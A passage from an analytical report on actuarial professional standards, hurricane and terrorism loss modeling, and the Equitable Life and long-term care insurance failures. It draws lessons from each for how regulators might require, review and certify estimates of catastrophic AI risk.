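Sensitivity tests can make an estimate look more stable than it is if she changes only one assumption at a time. In the example above, correcting any one of the five optimistic choices raises the estimate from $19.8 million to $22.0 million, but correcting all five together raises it to $33.6 million. ASOP No. 56 says that she "may consider" using a range of assumptions, but it does not prescribe which combinations to try.

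She should also validate the output by checking that it reasonably represents what is being modeled. One method is to run the model on the conditions of a past period and compare its output with what happened. Another is to test it on hold-out data, which she sets aside while building the model. For example, she might build it from claims between 2012 and 2021 and test how well it predicts those from 2022 and 2023. A model that fits the older claims closely but predicts the later ones badly may be overfitted, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the older data that do not recur. She could also compare the output with another model's.

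An AI developer could use hold-out data to check a model that predicts how well its next system will answer virology questions. The developer could not check an estimate of deaths from AI-assisted attacks this way, because it has no set of past catastrophes to split. It could compare two models of the same attack, but they might share mistaken assumptions.

Actuaries often use models built by others, such as vendors. An actuary with limited ability to understand how such a model works should disclose how far she relied on it. She should still make a reasonable attempt to learn its original purpose, general operation, main sensitivities, strengths and limitations. The Board first worked on these questions in the late 1990s because of the growing use of earthquake and hurricane models to set premiums.

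An actuary may also rely on experts in the fields behind a model, again disclosing the extent. In deciding how much to rely on them, she may consider whether they are experts in the right field, whether other experts have reviewed the model, and whether those experts disagree in ways that matter. She may also consider whether the underlying science "is likely to produce useful models" for the purpose. This last question is hard to answer for AI risk. An expert on viruses, for example, may have little basis for estimating how many people will try to misuse an AI model next year.

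### How much the rules leave to judgment

The requirements are much looser for outside review and record-keeping. Under ASOP No. 56, an actuary "may consider" having another qualified professional review her model, depending on its nature and complexity. She "should consider" preparing and keeping documentation. If she prepares it, another actuary should be able to use it to assess her work, but she decides how much to write. British actuaries, by comparison, have a separate professional standard on reviewing work.

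An actuary could therefore build a complicated model alone, show it to nobody, keep few notes, and still comply with these provisions if she had thought about the alternatives. A disciplinary board would struggle to prove that she had not. ASOP No. 41 does require a report that another actuary could appraise, but she may leave out content she believes is unnecessary or inappropriate in the circumstances, as long as she is prepared to justify doing so. When the Actuarial Standards Board adopted that standard in 2010, it decided against specifying what material actuaries should keep or for how long.

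The rules are flexible for practical reasons. A single standard covers both a small pension calculation in a spreadsheet and a financial model of a national insurer, and an outside review might cost more than the pension calculation itself. In 2010, 19 of the 37 comment letters on a draft of ASOP No. 41 included the objection that it seemed to require a full report in nearly all circumstances. The Board said it had not intended this, and agreed that complete disclosure was neither practical nor necessary in some internal and informal settings.

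The Board had a similar problem with margins, the extra prudence an actuary may add to an assumption. Some kinds of work require margins, but in others they would distort the result. After four drafts and 139 comment letters, the Board deleted the passage on margins from ASOP No. 56 because the guidance was not clear enough.

Rules this general are usable partly because stricter ones can supplement them. An Appointed Actuary must document her work, not just consider doing so, because state regulators have their own rules on her supporting report. AI regulators that adopted only the general standards would get useful disclosures about assumptions and responsibility, but they would have to write stricter rules themselves to make sure that someone checked the work and kept the records.

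### The revision of ASOP No. 41

The Board revises its standards through public drafts. A task force or committee writes a draft, the Board votes to release it, and actuaries and others can comment until a deadline. The Board posts signed comments on its website and does not consider anonymous ones. The reviewers summarize the significant objections and respond to them, and the Board may release further drafts before it votes to adopt a final text. Commenting counts toward the three hours of professionalism education that actuaries need each year, according to *The Actuary*.

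ASOP No. 41 has been going through this process since June 2022. The first draft received 38 comment letters, and the second, released in late 2024, received 28. The Actuarial Standards Board released a third on March 2, 2026, with comments due by June 1. The Board's *Comments on proposed ASOP No. 41 revision (Third exposure draft)* (2026) lists 21 letters, from individual actuaries, companies such as Allstate, and committees of the profession.

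At present, an actuary can stay silent about the reasonableness of someone else's assumption if it does not conflict significantly with her own view. The second draft of the Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice (ASOP) No. 41* would require her to state that she found the assumption reasonable, that it did not significantly conflict with her view, that it did, or that she could not judge it. If it conflicted or she could not judge it, she would also have to comment on how far users could rely on the results. Regulators could then no longer mistake her silence for a considered endorsement. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *ASB Approves a Third Exposure Draft of a Proposed Revision of ASOP* (2026), the main changes in the third draft are guidance on conflicts with standards for particular practice areas and a longer discussion of disclosures.

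The second draft also strengthened the rule on uncertainty. Under the current standard, actuaries should consider what cautions to include, while under the draft they should include information about possible uncertainty or risk, as appropriate. But the draft removed all the guidance on documentation, including the section on keeping files, which ASOP No. 56 refers to.

Several groups within the American Academy of Actuaries objected to parts of the third draft. The Academy's Life Practice Council (2026) wanted to delete "possible" from the rule on uncertainty, because actuaries would struggle to address every possible risk, however small. It also worried about assumptions prescribed by law, such as the tables required for some disability benefit reserves, which nobody has revised for a long time. The council asked whether actuaries should assume that regulators already know the tables are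 old, and wanted actuaries to be able to say that a prescribed assumption may be unreasonable.

A more basic dispute is over what an actuary can leave out. The third draft allowed actuaries to omit some disclosures if they judged that the intended users would be adequately informed without them. Kent, writing for the Academy's Casualty Practice Council, called this "a slippery slope", because regulators, auditors and examiners might need the missing information without being intended users. The council wanted to allow omissions in, say, a meeting with executives, but never in an actuarial report. The Academy's Health Practice Council (2026) proposed that regulators should always count as intended users of communications that support a regulatory filing. That rule would be worth copying for AI, because a developer might otherwise say it wrote its risk report for its own board.

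Kent also questioned the duty to explain changed conclusions on the "same assignment". She wanted the text to say so if the duty covers only corrected versions of one report, and she considered it too burdensome if it also covers each year's new opinion on the same insurer. A duty limited to corrected reports would be of little use for AI, because a regulator would most want an explanation when a developer's estimate changed from one model or year to the next.

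In *Comments on Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41* (2026), the American Academy of Actuaries' pension committees asked that the standard allow for reports by several actuaries, in which, for example, a health actuary takes responsibility for medical costs and a pension actuary for the rest. They also asked that actuaries have to disclose only the conflicts they know of or could reasonably discover, since someone at a large global firm may not know about its other offices' business.

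Earlier critics had focused on when an actuary needs to write a report at all. Becker (2025), writing for a Casualty Actuarial Society working group, called the second draft's guidance on this too broad, much as commenters had complained in 2010.

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* page still listed the third draft in June 2026. There is no sign that the Board has adopted the revision, so the 2010 standard appears to remain in force. The Board scheduled further meetings for September 21–23 and December 2–4. New standards normally take effect four months after adoption. Kent asked for a longer period because Appointed Actuaries often begin preparing their supporting documents more than four months before those documents are due.

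## Hurricane and terrorism loss models

Actuaries normally start from past claims, but an insurer can go decades without a very destructive hurricane. Until about 1990, US property insurers typically calculated catastrophe losses as a percentage of ordinary losses over twenty to thirty years, then added that percentage to their estimates of ordinary costs. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 39* (2026) describes how this method failed. Disasters such as Hurricane Hugo in 1989, Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994 cost more than insurers had thought possible, and several insurers and reinsurers became insolvent. The old claims were also a poor guide because people and property had since become more concentrated in exposed areas.

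Actuaries then turned to catastrophe models, which cover rare events with severe or widespread effects. Meteorologists, engineers and statisticians do much of the work of building these models, so actuaries often have to sign estimates that depend on science they cannot fully judge.

### How a catastrophe model works

A hurricane model estimates an insurer's losses in four steps:

1. **Simulated events.** The model generates a large set of hypothetical hurricanes, each with a path, a size, a strength and an annual chance of occurring.
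2. **Local intensity.** For each storm, it calculates the wind speed at every insured building.
3. **Damage.** It converts wind speed into damage, depending on the type of building. A wooden house from 1980 with a gable roof and unprotected windows will suffer more than one from 2007 with storm shutters and metal straps holding down the roof.
4. **Insured loss.** It applies each policy's deductible and limit, then adds up what the insurer must pay.

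Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 identical houses in one coastal county, each insured for $300,000 with a $6,000 deductible. For simplicity, the model contains only three types of storm, and each storm damages every house equally.

| Storm | Annual chance | Wind speed | Damage per house | Insurer pays per house | Total insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 85 mph | $12,000 | $6,000 | $60 million |
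| Strong | 2% | 120 mph | $60,000 | $54,000 | $540 million |
| Extreme | 0.5% | 155 mph | $180,000 | $174,000 | $1,740 million |

Multiplying each total by its annual chance gives $6 million, $10.8 million and $8.7 million. These add up to an expected loss of $25.5 million a year, or $2,550 per house.

The same table gives the annual chance of exceeding a given loss, assuming that each type of storm strikes at most once a year and that the types are independent. The insurer loses more than $500 million in any year with a strong or extreme storm, and the chance of such a year is 1 − (0.98 × 0.995), or about 2.5 percent. It loses more than $1 billion only if an extreme storm strikes, and the chance of that is 0.5 percent, or one in 200. A real model applies this calculation to a very large number of storms and produces a curve showing the chance of exceeding any amount.

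On these figures, there is a 47 percent chance that thirty years of claims would include no strong or extreme storm. An insurer with such a record would estimate its hurricane losses at about $6 million a year, less than a quarter of the true figure.

The model can still be wrong about how often storms occur. If the true chance of an extreme storm were 1 percent, the chance of losing more than $1 billion would double and the expected loss would rise to $34.2 million. Running more simulations would not reveal the error. But modelers can at least check the model's parts separately, by comparing its wind speeds with weather records and its damage estimates with claims from earlier storms.

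### Relying on models built by specialists

Most actuaries are not experts in catastrophe modeling and usually have to rely on other people's work, according to the Actuaries Institute's *The Use of Catastrophe Model Results by Actuaries* (2015). In 2000 the US Actuarial Standards Board adopted a standard for this situation, *Using Models Outside the Actuary's Area of Expertise*, which applied only to property and casualty insurance. The current version, *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38* (2021), covers catastrophe models in all areas of actuarial work, including models of terrorism and pandemics.

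Under ASOP No. 38, an actuary should decide how far to rely on experts and should have a basic understanding of the model. She should also evaluate whether the model suits her purpose, confirm that someone has properly validated it, and decide how to use the results. ASOP No. 38 is more demanding than ASOP No. 56, the general modeling standard.

Under ASOP No. 38, an actuary should take into account the model builders' expertise, outside reviews and known disagreements among experts, all of which she "may consider" under ASOP No. 56. For example, if meteorologists disagree about whether strong hurricanes are becoming more frequent, she should find out which view the model uses. She should also consider whether the model has been certified under any industry or regulatory standard.

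The actuary may rely on experts to answer these questions too, as long as she discloses this. She should know how much independent review the model has had, but ASOP No. 38 sets no minimum and does not require her to disclose confidential information. An actuary assessing an AI model under these rules could rely heavily on the developer's own scientists, and readers of her disclosure might not learn whether the scientists were right.

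### The revision of ASOP No. 39

ASOP No. 39 covers the next step, in which the actuary turns past losses and model results into an estimate of future costs. The version adopted in 2000 applies only to setting insurance prices and treats historical data as the default. The Actuarial Standards Board began revising it in 2021. Comments on the second draft closed on July 1, 2026, and the 2000 version still appears to be in force.

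The draft applies to a wider range of work, such as testing whether an insurer has enough capital, and to a wider range of events, including cyberattacks and pandemics. An actuary would have to disclose which events she had identified as possible causes of catastrophic losses, so a reader could see what she had left out. She should also consider using more than one model and adjusting for events that make each other worse, such as a second hurricane hitting damaged houses. Under ASOP No. 38 she need only consider keeping documentation, but under the draft she should prepare and keep it.

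For risks that change quickly, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, the person estimating the risk should ask how far existing models and past experience are still relevant. If the available simulation models are too immature to give reliable estimates, she should consider another reasonable method, such as scenario analysis, which means working out the effects of one possible event, or of several together, in words or numbers.

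A scenario can show what an event would cost without showing how likely the event is. Yet the draft also says the actuary should be satisfied that her estimates reasonably reflect the expected distribution of losses, which depends on both cost and likelihood. One commenter asked for more guidance on developing and using scenarios, but the Board decided the draft was detailed enough. The draft would therefore give little help to an actuary who has a good scenario but no basis for a probability.

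The draft's treatment of near misses would be more useful for AI, because near misses may be much of the evidence available to someone assessing severe AI risks. In an example from the draft's background notes, attackers try to steal customers' data from a company but fail because the company detects them early. An actuary pricing cyber insurance should still consider this event, although it caused no large loss. The notes also mention AI as a possible new source of catastrophic liability claims.

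### Florida's review of hurricane models

In Florida, a state panel of experts, rather than each insurer's actuary, evaluates hurricane models. The state created the panel in 1995, partly "to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals" (*Fla. Stat. 627.0628*). When home insurers file hurricane rates with the state, they must use, without adjustment, methods or models that the panel has accepted.

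The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) describes how a company gets a hurricane model approved. The company must explain how its model meets each standard on meteorology, statistics, building damage, insurance calculations and software. It also supplies references, a diagram of how the model's parts interact, and results such as expected losses by ZIP code and losses from past hurricanes. Experts in each field sign certifications.

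A separate Professional Team of meteorologists, statisticians, engineers, actuaries and computer scientists then visits the company. The team can examine code, claims data and engineering tests. It also has the company run the model under supervision, so that the company cannot recalibrate the model just to produce the results it wants. The commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on the modeling company Verisk describes a four-day visit in March 2025, which an external peer reviewer attended along with Verisk's staff.

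The commission votes after the Professional Team has reported. A model must pass every standard by majority vote, and a company can appeal if its model fails. Five of the commission's twelve seats were vacant in November 2025, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. The Professional Team includes experts in these fields, but its job is to verify information and compliance, not to judge whether a model is appropriate.

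Modelers were unwilling to reveal trade secrets at public meetings, where competitors could hear them. Since 2005 Florida law has therefore exempted these secrets from its rules on public records and meetings. Reviewers see the secrets at the modeler's offices or in a closed meeting of the commission. At the closed meeting, the modeler hands out numbered paper copies and collects them before anyone leaves the room. The state records the meeting, but the commission may vote only in public. It publishes the final submissions of accepted models without the trade secrets.

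An AI regulator could use a similar arrangement, since developers also have secrets to protect from competitors. The timetable would be harder to copy. Companies had until November 1, 2026, to seek approval under the 2025 standards, and the commission plans to vote between May and July 2027. An AI developer might have replaced its model by then. Florida allows some updates between full reviews, but a senior officer, an actuary, a statistician and a computer scientist must certify that the updated model is equivalent to the accepted one apart from the changes they disclose. They must also certify that they followed the standards of their own professions and that nobody influenced them to bias their opinion.

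### Why accepted models can disagree

State law requires the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to decide whether models are "accurate or reliable", but does not define these words. The commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and says that accuracy does not necessarily mean exact agreement with known facts. It considers a model reliable if repeated runs give statistically similar results without known bias.

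Several models can meet these definitions and still produce different estimates. The commission accepted six hurricane models under its 2023 standards, and it reviews each one independently. Suppose one model estimates an insurer's expected annual loss at $20 million and another at $32 million. The commission could accept both, although the second implies a price 60 percent higher before expenses.

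Since 2023, Florida has allowed insurers to average the results of two or more accepted models, Insurance Journal reported. In the example, the average would be $26 million. Averaging limits the influence of any one model and makes it less tempting to pick the lowest estimate, but it does not help if all the models contain the same error. Readers can measure how much the estimates differ, because companies run their models on the same set of insured properties and the commission publishes many of the results.

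Acceptance therefore means that qualified people examined a model and found that it met published standards. An AI regulator could certify risk models in the same sense, but the public might easily think the certificate meant that the estimates were correct.

### Terrorism and adversaries who adapt

Terrorists, unlike hurricanes, can adapt to defenses. They may respond to new barriers at one building by attacking another, or by switching from bombs to cyberattacks. The chance of an attack on a given target therefore depends partly on what defenders do, and past attacks may be of little help in predicting future ones. Criminals who use AI could adapt in the same way when a developer blocks one method.

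After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires certain insurers to offer terrorism coverage to businesses. After an attack, each insurer pays a deductible based on its premiums. If losses are extreme, the federal government pays most of the rest, and in some cases must recover the money through surcharges on later premiums.

The government also collects estimates of what terrorist attacks would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes this annual "data call", which began in 2016. The Treasury Department's Federal Insurance Office writes a detailed scenario, and insurers estimate what they would lose. Taking part has been mandatory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90 percent of the relevant companies respond. A contractor combines the answers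 and removes the companies' names before sending the results to the Treasury.

The Treasury's scenarios are very specific. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the one for 2024, in which a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and cesium-137, a radioactive material. The Treasury gives the coordinates, the wind speed and the area of contamination, and asks for losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider.

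An insurer can answer by finding which of its customers are in the affected area, estimating the damage and applying the terms of their policies, as in the later steps of a hurricane model. The Treasury has already chosen the event and does not ask how likely it is, so the insurer estimates the total insured loss but not the annual chance of the event.

Insurers and their advisers also use terrorism models to calculate expected losses, which requires an estimate of how often attacks will occur. ASOP No. 38 applies to actuaries who use these models, but it contains no method for estimating the probability that someone will choose to attack.

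### Carpenter's proposal for AI

Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and two coauthors proposed in August 2026 that the US government run a similar exercise for catastrophic AI risks. Each year, officials would write scenarios and insurers would estimate the losses. Carpenter and his coauthors argue that the scenarios alone would help governments find weaknesses and prepare countermeasures. Existing AI war games do not produce systematic loss estimates. The cost would probably be modest at first, since the federal terrorism insurance program spends only $4 million to $7 million a year.

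The theory behind the proposal goes further. In their 2025 paper, Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate probabilities as well as losses. They start from a standard insurance formula for total losses up to time *t*:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use the formula, an analyst must know something about what could go wrong. If nobody had imagined the extreme storm in the hurricane example, the expected annual loss would fall from $25.5 million to $16.8 million, and the chance of losing more than $1 billion would appear to be zero.

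Carpenter and his coauthors divide catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that have already happened. Writing scenarios moves events from the first group to the second, and underwriters then estimate their likelihood and cost. The paper recommends keeping the scenario writing and the estimation independent, which seems wise because people who have just written a vivid disaster story may overestimate its probability.

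Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit consider the unpredictability of AI catastrophes the greatest challenge to their proposal. An AI disaster could be global and could set off further disasters, whereas the terrorism exercise works because each scenario is narrow. They reply that many of the harms would be familiar. A pandemic or a massive cyberattack causes similar damage whether or not AI helped start it, so insurers' estimates for other disasters would still be useful. This argument is persuasive for pandemics and cyberattacks, but less so for an AI system that escapes human control. Insurers also know most about losses their policies cover, which might be a small part of the harm in a disaster that killed millions of people.

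The proposal also leaves the probability problem largely unsolved. It says that underwriting would discourage exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. But insurers in the Treasury's exercise must assume that the attack has happened, so a very unlikely scenario could produce a very large loss estimate with no indication of its likelihood. The 2025 paper would add probabilities, but it also says that probabilistic reasoning "loses much of its meaning" when analysts cannot list the possible outcomes. Even with more scenarios, nobody would know how much the list still left out.

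Carpenter and his coauthors point out that insuring terrorism seemed hopeless in late 2001 and is now a thriving business. That is a good reason to try the same for AI. It is weaker evidence that insurers can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack, because the market grew with a federal promise to pay most of the extreme losses.

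## Equitable Life and long-term care insurance: failures, peer review and discipline

Actuarial rules did not prevent two large failures in ordinary insurance, at the British pension provider Equitable Life and in the US market for long-term care insurance. For years, Equitable Life's actuaries calculated the company's liabilities without including a promise they knew about. Actuaries for long-term care insurance had to forecast how customers would behave before any insurer had tracked such customers into old age, and many of their forecasts were badly wrong.

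### The guarantee at Equitable Life

Equitable Life, founded in 1762, was a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. From 1957 to 1988 it sold pension policies with a guaranteed annuity rate, a minimum rate at which customers could turn their savings into a yearly income for life when they retired. *Equitable Life U.K* (Baranoff and O'Brien, 2016) puts the typical rate at £10 a year for every £100 saved. The company did not charge extra for the guarantee. While interest rates were high, retiring customers could get a better rate on the open market, so the guarantee cost the company nothing.

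A customer's savings had two parts. One was a guaranteed fund, which grew through annual bonuses that the company could not take back. The other was a terminal bonus, which the directors set when she retired. The company's yearly statements included the terminal bonus built up so far, so customers came to expect it.

In late 1993 market annuity rates fell below the rates the company had guaranteed. The company responded by cutting the terminal bonus of any customer who used the guarantee. Christopher Headdon, then the company's appointed actuary, explained the method to directors in a 1998 memorandum reproduced in the Equitable Life Inquiry's *Annuity Guarantees and the Hyman Case*. In his example, a customer has a guaranteed fund of £80,000, a terminal bonus of £20,000 and a guaranteed annuity rate of 10 percent, while the market rate is 9 percent.

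| Customer's choice | Fund | Yearly income | Cost to the company at market rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rate | £100,000 | £9,000 | £100,000 |
| Guaranteed rate, full bonus | £100,000 | £10,000 | £111,111 |
| Guaranteed rate, reduced bonus | £90,000 | £9,000 | £100,000 |

With the reduced bonus, she gained nothing by using the guarantee unless market rates fell much further. At a market rate of 7.5 percent, for example, her £100,000 would buy £7,500 a year, while the guaranteed £80,000 would buy £8,000 even with no terminal bonus.

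### How the company valued the guarantee

In its regulatory return for 1997, Equitable Life put the cost of the guarantees at zero, on the grounds that it could recover any cost from terminal bonuses. Headdon's own example shows a flaw in this reasoning, because at 7.5 percent an income of £8,000 would cost the company £106,667, which is £6,667 more than the customer's whole fund. The Faculty and Institute of Actuaries' *Report of the Corley Committee of Inquiry* (2001) made a similar point, that if the guarantee was worth something to policyholders in extreme conditions, it was also a liability of the company, however remote.

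In September 1998 Headdon told directors that the guarantees could cost about £1.5 billion if the company had to apply them to customers' full funds, but he expected to set aside about £100 million. The regulators then told insurers to assume that about 90 percent of eligible customers would use their guarantees. Equitable Life's return for 1998 showed a liability of £1,593 million, although the promises in the policies were the same as the year before.

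The company thought 90 percent was far too high, and its records seemed to support this. About 35,000 of these policies matured between 1993 and 2000, and only around 1,500 customers chose the guarantee. But customers had little reason to choose it, because the company cut their bonuses if they did. The company could not tell from these records what customers would do if a court stopped the cuts.

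A reinsurance contract reduced the 1998 liability to £784 million. Headdon had written in a side letter that the contract would be canceled if claims exceeded £100 million, and the company did not show this letter to the regulator.

At least one actuary inside the company objected early on. In November 1993 Andrew Soundy warned Roy Ranson that customers might think the approach underhand, and proposed alternatives. Ranson and Headdon overruled him. Ranson had held the post of appointed actuary, the person legally responsible for valuing the company's liabilities, since 1982. From 1991 to 1997 he was also chief executive, so an employee who doubted the appointed actuary's judgment had to complain to the man who ran the company.

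### The closure in 2000

After policyholders complained, the company paid for a test case. The High Court sided with the company in 1999, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in January 2000. On July 20, 2000, the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that the directors could not pay a smaller bonus to customers who used the guarantee, or recover the cost from guaranteed policyholders as a group. The ruling added about £1.5 billion to the company's liabilities. The company looked for a buyer, found none, and stopped taking new customers on December 8, 2000.

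Equitable Life was already weak when the court ruled against it. It would be harsh to blame actuaries for failing to predict the ruling, since the company's lawyers had expected to win, but Lord Penrose, who led the government's inquiry, concluded that the company was principally "the author of its own misfortunes". He observed that claims of £1.5 billion should not have brought down a company with £32 billion in funds. According to a ministerial statement summarizing his explanation (Hansard, 2004), the company had for years paid retiring customers more than their share of the assets, which had cost the fund £1.8 billion by the end of 2000.

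The company also rejected on principle the usual practice of keeping spare assets for bad years. At the end of 2000, it had reported policy values totaling £28.9 billion to customers but had £25.8 billion in assets to pay them. The company cut policy values in July 2001, though customers received the amounts their policies guaranteed. Parliament later approved full compensation for one group of pensioners. Most other policyholders got 22.4 percent of their estimated losses.

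### What the inquiries said about actuaries

Penrose (2004), in *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry*, blamed the company's managers first, but he also criticized the actuarial profession. The government then asked the economist Sir Derek Morris to review the profession as a whole. Morris (2005), in *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession*, summarized Penrose's main complaints:

- The profession's guidance reflected whatever its members could agree on, and left too much to each actuary's discretion.
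- An appointed actuary certified his own calculation of the company's liabilities. Auditors did not examine it, and no rule required another actuary to do so.
- The profession investigated only when someone complained, although customers could rarely judge the work and the effects of bad advice might take many years to appear.
- Actuaries were reluctant to criticize each other, and a conduct rule had at one time prevented them from criticizing fellow appointed actuaries.

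Government supervisors did not make up for these weaknesses. The parliamentary ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, found that the supervisors had relied on the appointed actuary to act as a whistle-blower and had failed to question how the company calculated its solvency. A regulator that relies on a signer to report problems also needs a way to detect problems with the signer's own conduct.

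The profession's own inquiry, chaired by the actuary Roger Corley, had been less critical in 2001. It found no evidence that any of the company's appointed actuaries had failed to take account of the guidance in force. Equitable Life's new management called the report a whitewash, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Equitable attacks actuaries report*. Corley's committee had no power to compel evidence, and its job was to review the guidance, not to judge individuals. But its finding is compatible with Penrose's, because when guidance leaves nearly every choice to the actuary, an actuary can take account of all of it and still report a large liability as zero.

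In late 2006 the profession's tribunal found Ranson, Headdon and Alan Nash, another actuary who had been chief executive, guilty of misconduct. It imposed no fines, according to Professional Adviser's *Guilty Equitable directors avoid misconduct fines*. A press report reposted by EMAG, a campaign group for policyholders, says that the profession expelled Ranson and admonished the other two. A law firm quoted in Professional Pensions considered the penalties severe by the profession's usual standards, but they came six years after the company closed to new customers and nine years after Ranson had left his posts.

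A separate disciplinary board looked at actuaries who had advised the regulators or worked on the company's audits. It closed those cases because it saw "no realistic prospect" of an adverse finding, according to The Independent's *No further action to be taken against Equitable Life actuaries*.

### Independent standards in Britain

Morris considered three ways to regulate actuaries: self-regulation, oversight by an independent body, and regulation by government. He thought self-regulation could no longer restore public confidence. A dedicated government regulator seemed too expensive for a profession with about 4,500 fully qualified practicing actuaries. He therefore recommended oversight by the Financial Reporting Council, which already oversaw accountants. A board within the Council would write technical standards, and the profession would continue to write ethical ones. There would be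 even fewer AI risk assessors at first, so the same cost argument would apply to them.

The Council took over technical standards in 2006 and still sets them. The second version of its general standard, Technical Actuarial Standard 100 (TAS 100), has applied since July 2023. It covers the identification of risks, judgment, data, assumptions, models, documentation and communication. Much of this resembles the US standards, but TAS 100 requires actuaries to document their work, while under the US modeling standard they need only consider doing so. TAS 100 also requires actuaries to tell users the nature and extent of any material uncertainty. Under such a rule, Equitable Life's actuaries would have had to tell the board that the zero in the 1997 return depended on an untested legal opinion about bonuses.

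Life insurers' boards also took on more responsibility. In December 2004 the Financial Services Authority, then the insurance regulator, abolished the appointed actuary role in life insurance. From then on, auditors of life insurers had to take advice from a "reviewing actuary" independent of the company.

### Would peer review have helped?

Corley's committee considered whether review by a second actuary would have changed what happened at Equitable Life. It thought an internal reviewer would probably not have challenged any of the decisions. An outsider who knew how other insurers worked might have noticed that the company was unusual in relying on terminal bonuses to pay for guarantees, in some of its technical assumptions, and in how it valued liabilities in its public accounts. But the outsider might also have accepted the company's answers. The committee concluded that external review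 "could possibly have made a difference", and recommended making it compulsory for appointed actuaries.

The profession's current rule on reviewing work, Actuarial Profession Standard X2 (APS X2), is more flexible than that. It has been in force since 2015 and applies to members of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries in all fields. An actuary must consider whether someone with suitable experience should review her work, and whether the review should be an independent peer review. An independent reviewer must have had no other part in the work and have enough expertise to have taken responsibility for it, but can be a colleague at the same company.

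APS X2 would therefore allow the kind of internal review that Corley's committee thought would have failed at Equitable Life. A colleague can catch a wrong formula or a missing file, but is less likely to question a policy that the chief executive designed and everyone else there accepts. The same limit applies when one team at an AI developer reviews another's risk estimate, which is a good reason to want outside reviewers, such as those who have examined Anthropic's risk reports.

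Morris also preferred outside scrutiny because actuaries' duty to report colleagues who broke the rules gave way to their duty to keep clients' secrets. He considered requiring clients to waive confidentiality but decided against it, partly because actuaries might leave the profession to keep offering confidential advice. Independent reviewers could examine the work without relying on a colleague to break a confidence. For this to work, Morris wrote, reviewers had to be able to report violations to the profession or the regulator.

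### Long-term care insurance

Long-term care insurance pays for a nursing home or help at home when a person can no longer manage everyday tasks such as washing and dressing. Americans typically buy it in their fifties or sixties, and those who claim typically do so in their eighties. The insurer charges more than it needs in the early years and saves the difference for later claims. A customer who drops a traditional policy usually gets nothing back, and the insurer keeps what it saved. An actuary who expects more customers to drop their policies can therefore justify a lower premium.

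Actuaries who priced early long-term care policies commonly assumed that about 5 percent of customers would drop their coverage each year in the long run. The actual rate was closer to 1 percent.

If 1,000 people buy policies at age 60 and 5 percent of the remaining customers leave each year, about 358 will still have coverage at 80, ignoring deaths (1,000 × 0.95²⁰). If 1 percent leave each year, about 818 will (1,000 × 0.99²⁰). An insurer that planned for 5 percent but saw 1 percent would have more than twice as many people who might claim as it expected. The extra customers would keep paying premiums, which would offset part of the cost, but those premiums were too low from the start.

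Actuaries had little relevant data when they chose these rates. The market began to grow quickly only in the late 1980s and grew most in the 1990s, so no insurer had watched a large group of buyers grow old. Actuaries based the rates on other kinds of health insurance, in which customers often switch companies. Long-term care customers had good reasons to stay, since a new policy costs much more at 75 than at 60, and someone who is already ill may not be able to buy one. Insurers also earned less on their investments than they had expected, and many claims lasted longer. Most of these errors increased the shortfall, and the largest claims came decades after the sale.

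Several insurers later found that they had set aside far too little:

- Genworth, one of the largest sellers, increased its reserves for existing long-term care claims by $531 million in the third quarter of 2014.
- Penn Treaty went into liquidation in 2017 with less than $1 billion in assets and roughly $4 billion in projected liabilities.
- General Electric, which had reinsured other companies' policies, announced an after-tax charge of $6.2 billion in January 2018. It expected to put about $15 billion into its insurance business over seven years.

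Insurers also asked state regulators for permission to raise premiums, often repeatedly, so customers paid for part of the error.

### Did the actuaries break any rules?

Pricing a policy on a 5 percent rate did not in itself violate US standards. Under those standards, an actuary should use relevant experience when it exists and look elsewhere when it does not, and borrowing from other health insurance was a reasonable start. An actuary who explained that choice could meet the standards even if the rate was wrong by a factor of five.

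This defense weakened as evidence accumulated. Once an insurer had ten years of records showing that few customers were leaving, its actuaries had much less excuse for keeping the old rate. How quickly they changed their assumptions matters more in judging them than whether they guessed correctly at the start.

The best-known penalty was paid by a company, General Electric, rather than by actuaries. In December 2020 it agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, without admitting or denying them. In the part of the case about long-term care insurance, the commission said that from 2015 to 2017 the company had lowered its projections of future claim costs without telling investors how uncertain those projections were.

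State regulators had already changed the rules for new policies. In 2000 the NAIC revised its model regulation so that an actuary must certify that the initial premiums are enough to cover costs under "moderately adverse" conditions, without planned premium increases. The requirement makes optimistic pricing harder to defend, but the actuary still has to decide what counts as moderately adverse.

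Equitable Life is therefore the clearer case of misconduct, while much of the long-term care failure seems to have been honest error. AI developers could fail in either way. A developer might leave a known danger out of its estimate, as Equitable Life did with its guarantees, and rules on disclosure and outside review could help expose that. Or it might assume that people will misuse a new model about as often as they misused older ones. A reviewer could confirm that the developer had stated this assumption clearly, but nobody would know whether it was right until people had used the model for some time.

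### Discipline in numbers

The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, the US disciplinary board, dealt with 138 cases in 2025 (*Annual Summary of Activities*, 2026). Of these, 114 were requests for guidance from actuaries, and the other 24 were inquiries into possible violations. The board closed nine inquiries during the year, dismissing one, dismissing five with guidance, counseling one actuary, and recommending discipline in two cases.

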